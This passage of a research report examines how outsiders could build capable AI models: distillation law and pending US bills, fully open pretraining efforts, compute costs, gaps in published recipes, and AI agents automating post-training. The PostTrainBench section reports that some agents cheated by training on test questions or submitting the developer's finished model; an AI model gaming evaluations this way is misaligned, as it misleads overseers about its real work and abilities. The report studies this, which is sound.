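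Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, so it is hard to apply to answers that a provider sells to the public. Tiwari sees a possible argument in *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about insurance quotes. The defendants had a hacker scrape 43 million quotes from a public website and used them in a competing service. The appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that using a bot to collect more quotes than a person feasibly could might be improper. But a distiller who pays for access has express permission to send requests, while a website's visitors have only implied permission to look. To apply the case to distillation, a court would have to decide that the scale of the requests could make permitted access improper.

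Contract law is the most direct tool, because the major providers' terms forbid customers from training competing systems on the answers. But these terms bind only those who agree to them, and a company that buys recorded answers from a broker may not have done so.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-misuse law, forbids access without authorisation. A customer with a valid account and a paid subscription has authorisation, even when using the service for a forbidden purpose. The 2026 allegations are stronger on this point than Tiwari's example because they involve fraudulent accounts. But a judgment in an American court may have little effect on a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that this law and the federal trade-secrets act would be adequate against organised, state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale.

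### The bills before Congress

H.R. 8283 is the furthest advanced of the bills. Representative Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

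- it gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the requests. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, the Commerce Department would consider restricting exports to them, and the president could freeze their assets in the United States.

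The Center for Data Innovation objects that the definition is too broad because it relies on terms of service. Under the third condition, a provider's own terms help decide who counts as an attacker. The bill covers foreign attackers in any country, so a doctoral student in Toronto who trained a small model on a closed model's answers, against the provider's terms, would seem to count as one. A California company that did the same on a far larger scale would not, because the bill applies only to foreigners, as Tiwari also points out.

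The Senate's BLADE Act, introduced in August, takes a similar approach. It would require a public list of distillers, followed by export controls and financial sanctions, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Tiwari reports that both bills were still in committee.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Harrigan and Whitesides introduced on 22 October, contains no penalties. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on detecting and preventing distillation attacks. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models, as Johnson notes. The penalties in the other two bills already depend on that definition. NIST would have 180 days to begin consulting industry, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the guidance, according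 to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The Act is now with the House science committee.

### After the answers are public

All these rules apply to querying the closed model. The three conditions in H.R. 8283, for example, all describe the querying. A person who later downloads the recorded answers has sent no requests, used no account and accepted no terms. Copyright probably doesn't cover the answers. Trade-secret law can sometimes apply to people who knowingly acquire a stolen secret, but a court would first have to accept that answers sold to the public were secret, and posting them openly would weaken that claim further.

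SWE-smith's published trajectories include thousands of recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software. Anyone can train on them without becoming Anthropic's customer, and they would remain available even if Anthropic closed all its accounts.

A closed model's abilities can also spread to models that were never trained on its answers. Z.AI, one of the six accused companies, makes the GLM models that served as teachers for SERA and OpenThoughts-Agent. If those GLM models did learn from American ones, which the allegations don't establish, some of a closed model's ability has passed into an open-weight model, then into two public datasets, and then into any model trained on them. The researchers who built or trained on those datasets needed no access to a closed model and had no practical way to check where GLM's skill came from.

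## Can a capable model be built from scratch with public data and code?

The routes described so far all rely on somebody else's model, either a downloaded base model or the teacher that wrote the recorded answers. A builder who pretrains a model on a public corpus needs neither, so they could not be stopped by a rule against releasing weights or by a provider closing their account. Several groups have done this and published most of what they used. Their best models come close to open-weight models of the same size on mathematics and reasoning, and the chips cost a few million dollars. There is much less evidence about how well these models work as agents.

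### What the fully open developers publish

The most complete release comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 has published every stage of their development. Outsiders can download a 9-trillion-token pool of cleaned text, the mixture of about 6 trillion tokens that Ai2 drew from it, the code for filtering, training and testing, the weights at intermediate points, and the training logs. Ai2 also offers a 150-billion-token sample for people who can run only small experiments.

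The Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly funded academic consortium, released two models described in *Apertus* (2025), the larger with 70 billion parameters. It published the weights along with its recipes for preparing the data, its test suites and other training records.

Marin, a project with Stanford roots that is now part of the research organisation Open Athena, publishes its code, experiments and training curves online as it works. Its first large model had 32 billion parameters. In Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team describes how one researcher kept the run going all summer, mostly alongside other work, and switched architectures partway through. Marin also published a retrospective on the run's faults, including spikes in the training loss that led some outside readers to tell the team the run was doomed.

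In August 2026 Marin began pretraining a far larger model on 18 trillion tokens. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule, and explains each design choice.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters and 55 billion active, is the largest model in this group that was also post-trained. Nvidia released the base and finished weights, the recipe, RL environments and training data. But when it announced the Nemotron 3 family, it promised only the data it has the right to redistribute, so anyone rebuilding the corpus would have to replace whatever Nvidia could not share. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* divides the corpus into 19 categories, and filtered or machine-rewritten web pages make up about 49% of the first 15 trillion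 tokens.

Other developers already build on Nvidia's data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the contents of a corpus of roughly 23 trillion tokens. At least 23% of the corpus comes from Nvidia's public datasets, each repeated two to six times.

### How Ai2 filtered the web

Most of Olmo 3's corpus, called Dolma 3, comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 snapshots of the archive and removed about 96% of the documents:

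| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 |
| Remove spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English | 38.8 |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 |
| Remove near-copies, keeping the most recent version | 9.8 |
| Cut long passages that recur across pages, such as menus and footers | 9.7 |

They took most of the rules in the first round from DCLM, an earlier public corpus, and some settings for their collection of academic papers from FineWeb, another public corpus. They wrote and published their own tool for finding duplicates at this scale.

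Next they sorted the remaining pages with two small classifiers. One assigned each page to one of 24 topics, and the other scored its quality by how closely it resembled a set of good examples. This gave 480 bins (24 topics × 20 quality levels) containing about 8 trillion tokens.

To decide how much to take from each topic, they trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture. They then fitted a formula that predicts how well any other mixture would do, and used it to search for the best one. This mixture has a far higher proportion of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic they favoured higher-quality pages. In one example, they discard the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times. They completed the corpus by adding program code, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and 108 million academic papers.

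Outsiders can skip all these steps by downloading Dolma 3. If they dislike Ai2's choices, they can mix the data differently, because the 9-trillion-token pool and the tools are also public.

### Text that other models wrote

Even this route relies partly on models trained by others. Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality classifier on good examples drawn largely from collections of chatbot conversations, and they used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models to find academic papers containing personal information. Their pretraining corpus is mostly natural text, but they then trained the base model on another 100 billion tokens that included worked reasoning and instructions, some of it synthetic.

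Nvidia relied on other models far more. It used the Chinese open-weight Qwen3 models to write legal summaries, factual questions and moral reasoning for Nemotron 3 Ultra's corpus. In one test, training a Nemotron base model on 100 billion tokens that included synthetic questions and answers raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 30.8 to 41.9. Nvidia modelled the synthetic questions on the training portions of public benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

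*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model trained on Nvidia's data, notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on one of these datasets must meet conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because Qwen and DeepSeek models generated the examples.

If governments stopped the release of new open-weight models, builders could still use the synthetic text already in public corpora. They would lose new text from stronger models, though, and newer corpora seem to rely more on model-written text. The American start-up Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, and Arcee AI's *trinity large* reports that over 8 trillion of them were synthetic.

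### The computing bill

The amount of computing for pretraining follows from a simple rule. To process one token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, that gives:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

For 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the total is $6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$.

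An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision Ai2 used, and Ettinger and colleagues achieved about 41% of that. At this speed the run needs about 780,000 chip-hours, which would take 32 days on 1,024 chips and cost $1.6 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Ai2 trained the actual 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, using 512 chips for 9.5 days and 1,024 chips for another 35 days. That comes to about 977,000 chip-hours, over a third more than the 715,000 the rule gives for that many tokens. Ettinger and colleagues say their durations include restarts after crashes and other engineering trouble.

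Ai2 puts the total at $2.75 million for the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. This includes post-training, with several runs that differed only in their settings. It excludes salaries, developing the recipe on smaller models, and a further 21 days of RL on 224 chips that produced the improved Olmo 3.1. The extra RL would add about $226,000 at the same price.

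Choosing the data mixture took little compute compared with the main run. Each test model had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens. Ai2's rule of thumb is five models per topic, so 24 topics need about 120 models, or roughly 6 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the main run.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, $N$ is the number of active ones:

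| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Estimated FLOP | What the developer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 | 5.5 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Up to 1,024 H100 chips, $2.75 million with post-training |
| Marin 32B | 32 | 6.4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Google's own chips |
| Trinity Large | 13 | 17 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 B300 chips for 33 days, about $20 million |
| Marin 535B | 23 | 18 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Donated computing, about eleven weeks |
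| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 | 20 | 6.6 × 10^24 | Nvidia's own chips |

All five estimates are below one hundredth of Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27.

The figures for Trinity Large come from Arcee AI and The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. By the rule, the model needed only slightly more computing than Olmo 3, but it cost seven times as much. Pretraining took 33 days and about 1.6 million chip-hours. If chips were the only expense, $20 million would work out to over $12 per chip-hour. Much of the money presumably went to other things, such as generating the synthetic data.

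The rule also doesn't account for how much efficiency varies between teams. Dividing Trinity Large's estimated training compute by its chip-hours gives about 230 trillion operations per second per chip. NVIDIA reports 1,648 trillion, seven times as many, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on systems with the same generation of chip. A vendor's record run is a poor guide to what a start-up will achieve, and a builder without an experienced team would probably pay several times what the best published speeds suggest.

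Few organisations have paid these costs, and most of the money has come from a small number of donors. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open AI infrastructure. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the computing for the largest Marin run came from a gift by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains when more people can train models. Without Nvidia and Huang, there would be much less fully open work at this scale.

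The supply also depends on a few people and institutions. From August to November 2026, Ai2 announced new training software for large models that activate only some of their parameters, but no successor to Olmo 3. Nathan Lambert, who had helped lead Ai2's post-training work, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3.

### How good are the results?

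Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, is about level with Qwen3-32B, although Ettinger and colleagues estimate that they trained it on about a sixth as many tokens:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (fully open) | Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | R1 distilled into Qwen 32B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
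| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 80.1 | 88.3 | 69.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 57.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

The builders chose the tests, but the weaknesses they report are believable. Their model is furthest behind on scientific knowledge, and their base model also did worse than the older Qwen2.5 on science questions, scoring 74.5 to its 82.2. In their comparison of base models, Marin 32B beat Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B on only 8 of 39 tests.

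None of the 16 tests in Ai2's main comparison measures agent work, so the gap with closed models on such work has to be estimated from Qwen3-32B. After Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned that model on public trajectories, it still scored less than half as high on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as the closed models of early 2026. Olmo 3.1 Think would probably do about as well as Qwen3-32B with the same training, and closed developers have released stronger models since.

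Nemotron 3 Ultra is much closer to the leading models. Nvidia claims that it matches large Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on a wide range of agent and reasoning tests. Outside testing in July 2026 was slightly less favorable. Artificial Analysis gave the model 38 on a combined index, as reported in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. Inkling, an open-weight model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, scored 41 and still trailed the best Chinese models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 24.

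Trinity Large, which Arcee built from scratch, shows that a start-up with $20 million can come close to a leading closed model on at least some agent work. According to its model card, the reasoning version scored 91.9 on PinchBench, an agent test, against 93.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was wider on graduate-level science, where it scored 76.3 against 89.2. This doesn't show that public data is enough, because a specialist company curated the training data for Arcee.

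The 535-billion-parameter Marin model, which had just finished pretraining in November 2026, will be the more useful test for outsiders who can use only public material. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team has already built a complete post-training pipeline for a smaller model, so agent results may follow.

### Does pretraining decide what a model can do?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out a theory that would make the base model decisive. In his view, a model gains its abilities when a developer pretrains it on a vast body of text using a large computer. Prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw out abilities it already has.

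His evidence is *log-perplexity*, the average penalty per token on text held back from training. It is the same $-\log p$ that pretraining reduces, so lower is better. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the log-perplexity:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
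| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, which he can't name in advance |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this number, and to cross them only when their ability to monitor AI has improved enough. He admits nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value.

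One objection is that pretraining is only part of the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The reception of GPT-4.5 also counts against Pachocki's argument. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Its successor, GPT-5, used less computing power for pretraining and did better.

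Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. He can still say that GPT-4's base model contained those abilities and later training drew them out, but almost any gain from post-training can be described this way afterwards. A fair test would predict, from log-perplexity alone, how much a given base model will gain, and he makes no such prediction in his essay. Mowshowitz also notes that the link between log-perplexity and mathematical ability may exist partly because everything about the models was improving at once.

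The figures are also hard to compare across developers, who train on different data and split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed, held-out snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

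Microsoft avoided the comparison problem once by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's private dataset, with permission and with text split the same way. It measured a penalty of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Olmo's and Marin's developers would need the same permission. Marin reports its penalty on Paloma, a public benchmark, so its values can't be compared with OpenAI's.

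If Pachocki is right, published post-training recipes are of little use to anyone without a strong base model. The attempts to rebuild R1 are consistent with this. RL greatly improved DeepSeek's strong base model, but Siri's tiny base model learned little from it beyond arithmetic.

Recipes therefore matter most while strong base models are easy to download, as they are now. If governments stopped new releases, outsiders could keep applying better recipes to the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron weights they already hold. The gains would shrink if training can draw only a limited amount of ability out of each base model. Once those gains ran out, outsiders would need to pretrain a better model, and published knowledge about pretraining would matter most.

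Much of that knowledge is already public. Hall reports that Marin released models and formulas that predict the performance of runs 300 times larger to within 0.2%. The team announced its predicted loss for a 129-billion-parameter model before training it, and the actual loss was within 1% of the prediction. Outsiders can use such formulas to compare designs on small models before paying for a large run. The recipe for that model was also 6.7 times as efficient as Marin's earlier one in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient in practice on an older generation of Google's chips. For a builder with a fixed budget, the practical gain is equivalent to having 3.6 times as many chips.

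## What do published recipes leave out?

A builder who has the data and the money still needs to know how to run the training. Much of that knowledge comes from technical reports such as the one on R1, which are detailed but never complete. They leave out the training data, the infrastructure, the failed experiments, and the skill of the people who did the work. Developers already leave these gaps for their own reasons, which informally restricts what gets published. If outsiders can work around the gaps quickly, a legal restriction would have to cover much more than companies already withhold.

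### The training data

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's V4 models in unusual detail. For the larger model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), it gives the number and width of the layers, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the amount of text in each update, and the schedule for lengthening the training texts from about 4,000 tokens to a million. DeepSeek trained this model on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost nine times as much as Olmo 3. Anyone who could afford a run of that size could copy most of the settings.

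DeepSeek published too little about its training data for others to copy it. Raoof and colleagues point out that it spends more than 50 pages on architecture and training but two paragraphs on the data. DeepSeek names the kinds of text in the corpus, such as mathematics, code, web pages and scientific papers, and mentions that it removed templated web pages and added "agentic data" partway through to improve coding. It doesn't give the proportions, sources or filtering rules, or explain who or what produced the agentic data. Ai2 published all of this for Olmo 3, including the number of documents left after each filter.

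DeepSeek's account of post-training has the same gap. DeepSeek gives the formula for merging its specialist models, but it describes the examples for each specialist only as high-quality and subject-specific, without saying how many there were or where they came from.

One reason for this pattern is that a developer who releases weights has little to gain from hiding the architecture, since nobody could run the model without it. The training data can't be fully recovered from the weights, so a company can release the weights and keep the data secret. Companies may also have legal reasons for secrecy. American agencies accuse DeepSeek of training on other companies' answers, and nobody can check that from two paragraphs of description.

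The gap closes sooner if somebody publishes a substitute. Two weeks after R1's release, an update to Hugging Face's *Open-R1* project already listed several public reasoning datasets, including one of 114,000 examples and one of about 800,000. Outsiders could produce them so quickly because R1's weights were public.

Good data for general agents took much longer to appear. SWE-smith came out in 2025, but OpenThoughts-Agent only in June 2026. Finding out which data works takes many trials. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to develop their recipe for reasoning data.

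### The infrastructure

When Hugging Face's *Open-R1* project began in January 2025, its founders listed three things they could not learn from DeepSeek's report: how DeepSeek had collected its reasoning data, which training settings worked best and how these varied with model size and family, and how much computing and data a given level of reasoning required. The settings were unknown because DeepSeek had released no training code.

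The missing code was the easiest part to replace. Within about a week, Hugging Face had added GRPO to its public training library, and an outside developer had used it to reproduce the learning curve on a small scale, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Hugging Face's team spent the same week on the more tedious problem of getting R1 to write answers fast enough to build a dataset. R1 just fits on 16 H100 chips, but there it could handle only eight requests at a time, because its answers averaged 6,000 tokens and filled the memory reserved for unfinished text. With 32 chips it handled 32 requests at a time.

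The chips were still partly idle because the program sent requests in batches, and each batch waited for the slowest answer in the previous one. Sending a new request whenever an old one finished fixed this. Readers wouldn't expect a paper about reasoning to include details like these, but each team has to find them or get them from someone who has.

In the peer-reviewed version of its paper, published in September 2025, DeepSeek itself answered many of the questions about settings. The question about computing and data still has only partial answers, such as the law that He, Chen and colleagues fitted in October 2026 for agent training on small models.

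A good description of infrastructure can also save a team from errors it might not notice. DeepSeek's account of V4 gives an example. On a large cluster, chips fail and urgent jobs push out others, so the model is often stopped halfway through an answer. DeepSeek explains that restarting the answer, the obvious remedy, skews the training data toward short answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption.

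A made-up case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to write an answer of 2,000 tokens or one of 20,000, and an interruption hits 5% of the time in each 1,000 tokens. The short answer survives with probability $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ and the long one with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. If the program restarts every interrupted answer from nothing, the share of short answers in the training data becomes

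$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.36} \approx 72\%$$

although the model itself would have written them half the time. RL on this data would then teach the model to be brief for no good reason. DeepSeek avoids the problem by saving every token as the model writes it and resuming from there.

Until recently, public training software handled some problems specific to agents badly. Agent Lightning's developers, He and colleagues, found that the popular frameworks left several basic choices unexplained. For example, when a program reads an agent's text back, it may split the text into different tokens than the agent produced ("hav" and "ing" instead of "h" and "aving"). Some frameworks then quietly restore the original tokens, so the model trains on a prompt it never saw. He and colleagues also noted a lack of data and complete training scripts for coding agents, and released their own.

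Hugging Face has written manuals to close this gap. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models*, the company's *Ultra-Scale Playbook* has nearly 100 pages on how to spread training over many chips. It draws on more than 4,000 experiments, which used up to 512 GPUs and about a year of computing time.

### The experiments that failed

Published reports describe the run that worked and leave out the dead ends. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training the small model SmolLM3, criticizes published research for this "rosy retrospection". It reports that changes that helped in small tests sometimes failed at full size, and that the team had to restart the main run after one trillion tokens. The finished model trained on 11 trillion tokens, so the restart added about 9% to the computing for that run.

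Some of the dead ends are hard to guess. Small models trained on a lot of scientific papers can do worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text. This is apparently because they are so specialised and unlike ordinary writing. Someone who doesn't know this might well waste a test run, or even a full training run, finding out.

DeepSeek is fairly open about one failure in training V4. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, kept jumping upwards. Going back to an earlier copy of the weights helped only until the next jump. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and found two remedies. The first caps certain values at 10. The second uses slightly older weights to choose each token's route. This slows training by about 20%, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump. The company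 admits it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works. It doesn't say how many others it tried, or how much extra computing the problem required.

An outsider can copy the published remedies, but they may not work on a different model. In attempts to reproduce R1, one team did well without the penalty for drift, while another could not train without it.

Null results are rarer still in print. Raoof and colleagues published theirs, including failed attempts to improve tasks by rewriting them. Each of their tests cost about $320 at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the cost of the teacher. A frontier developer's experiments on large models must cost far more, and hardly anyone outside the company sees the results.

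### Skill that nobody writes down

Even if a developer published its data, its code and a full log of its failures, some knowledge would be missing. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face among a thousand others, but few can explain how.

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that documents and computer programs were not enough to design a bomb with confidence. Designers also relied on judgement they had learned from older colleagues and from comparing their predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation retired without passing this judgement on, the ability to design bombs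 would partly disappear, and later designers would have to reinvent it.

The Soviet atomic bomb is often used to illustrate how a written design leaves out practical skill. The spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium design by 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its copy in 1949. Missing skill explains only part of that four-year gap, since the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and make the plutonium.

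Practitioners describe training AI models in similar terms. Hugging Face calls it a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the R1 paper, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper.

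Training recipes differ from weapons in two important ways, though. First, training code is itself the procedure, so anybody with the right chips can run it without understanding it. DeepSeek doesn't entirely know why its cap of 10 works, and the cap works just as well for a reader who has no idea. Teams routinely rely on this. Kimi K2's developers started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen's first models started from Llama's. A newcomer therefore benefits from thousands of other people's experiments without learning what they were.

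Practice is also cheap at small scale. With TinyZero, a student could watch a small model learn to check its own arithmetic for under $30, while a weapons designer might wait years for a test. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Llama 3.

Published recipes leave out the judgement people need when a run doesn't go as the code assumes. Somebody has to decide whether a jump in the penalty will pass or whether to throw away a week of computing, and whether to trust a small test. Choosing data also takes judgement, because intuition about quality is often wrong. The need for this tacit knowledge is therefore a fairly strong barrier to a large, novel run but a weak one to repeating an existing recipe, and most of the routes in this report are repeats.

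### Disclosure has changed since GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's settings but not its weights, training code or dataset. EleutherAI, a group made up largely of volunteers, began writing code for an open equivalent in December 2020 and released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. It took its settings largely from GPT-3 because it could not afford to search for better ones at that size. It had to make its own dataset, the Pile, parts of which Meta reused for OPT-175B in May 2022.

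Estimates made in 2022 of how much each gap slowed outsiders are informed guesses with wide ranges. Access to OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta, which had a stronger engineering staff, about two weeks. EleutherAI lost about a month because it lacked a ready dataset. The published settings saved a later team roughly 8% of its computing. If these guesses are right, the missing material delayed outsiders by months, but a full-size copy of GPT-3 took two years to arrive. Most of the wait must have had other causes, presumably the need for money and chips and the time it took to assemble a team.

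The leading American developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023 without the model's size, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave large developers an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from new criteria and newly included companies. The companies were least open about training data and computing, among other things, and those two omissions matter most here.

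Detailed recipes now come mainly from developers of open-weight models, whose models are slightly behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best closed models by about three to six months, though this is the company's own judgement and covers only reasoning. If the estimate is about right, an outsider who follows published recipes starts at least that far behind, plus the time needed to repeat them.

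### Can AI agents supply the missing skill?

An AI agent might be able to supply the skill instead of a person. If an agent can prepare data, write training code and fix a failed run, an outsider with little experience could give it a base model and a goal.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this. They gave each agent a small base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target test, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agent had to find its own data and write its own code. Four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. Computing for each combination cost at most about $30.

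They combined the seven tests into one score by giving each test this weight, scaled so that the weights sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the average score on test $i$ of the versions that the models' developers post-trained, and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base models' average score. Tests on which the developers gained less therefore count for more. They gained 27.5 points on the AIME and 66.6 on primary-school word problems, so a point on the AIME counts about 2.4 times as much as a point on the word problems.

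In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model to write short programs. Claude collected about 200,000 examples and wrote a filter to keep out problems from the test. After nearly six hours, training was only 38% finished, and it then timed out. Claude cut the set to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and used its last hour for a longer run. The Gemma model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the run cost $4.62 in model fees.

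In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the official versions. The agent's gain is less impressive given that the base models scored 18.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading and submitting the developer's finished model.

By November, the scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol in its standard harness and 39.0 for a specialised system that uses the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The specialised system closed 72% of the gap between the base models and the official ones, up from about 36% for the best agent in March.

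The specialised system's builders noticed that agents tend to settle on one training method at the start and only adjust it afterwards, so they collected more than 300 published papers on data and training into a library. One agent reads the library and lists methods to try, then other agents change one component at a time and record what happened. On the smallest base model, the system scored 37.8 with both features and 32.5 without the planning step that uses the library. If an agent can find and apply a published method, the method no longer needs a skilled reader.

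Writing down human skill helps in the same way. *AutoTrainess* (2026) turns the experience of people who train models into instructions and tools that an agent can call, covering data, training, evaluation and record-keeping. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0 to 26.9 on the same test. But about two thirds of that gain came from function calling, where the model mostly has to learn an exact format, and the score for creative writing fell.

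There are other reasons to discount these results. The models were tiny, and each agent trained a model for one test at a time, while the official versions had to do well on many tasks. On the AIME, the best specialised system scored 11.4, against 29.2 for the official models. No one has shown an agent managing a training run on thousands of chips without help.

Open-ended research is harder for agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two tests in which an agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' own authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never substantially changed their approach afterwards, a habit that *TrainExplorer*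 was built to correct. Two cases are very few, and researchers may favour their own way of answering a question. Even so, the agents' success at engineering and weakness in judgement fit what practitioners say about tacit skill.

That split suits an outsider, because repeating a recipe is mostly engineering and other people have already chosen the question. The agents would help much less with overtaking the developers who wrote the recipe. A tool-only regime could forbid new agents of this kind, but anyone can already download the weights of some capable ones, such as Kimi K3, which scored 32.0 on the post-training test in an ordinary harness.

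### How long each gap lasts

The evidence supports only rough estimates, and they differ a good deal between someone who adapts an open base model and someone who trains a large one:

| What is missing | Delay when adapting an open base model | Delay when pretraining a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Weeks for mathematics, about a year for general agent work | Small if a public corpus is good enough, unknown for matching the best closed models |
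| Infrastructure | Days to a few months | Months |
| Failed experiments | Days to weeks for each wrong turn | Weeks to months, plus the wasted computing |
| Skill | Weeks, and falling as agents improve | A year or more, unless the team hires people who have it |

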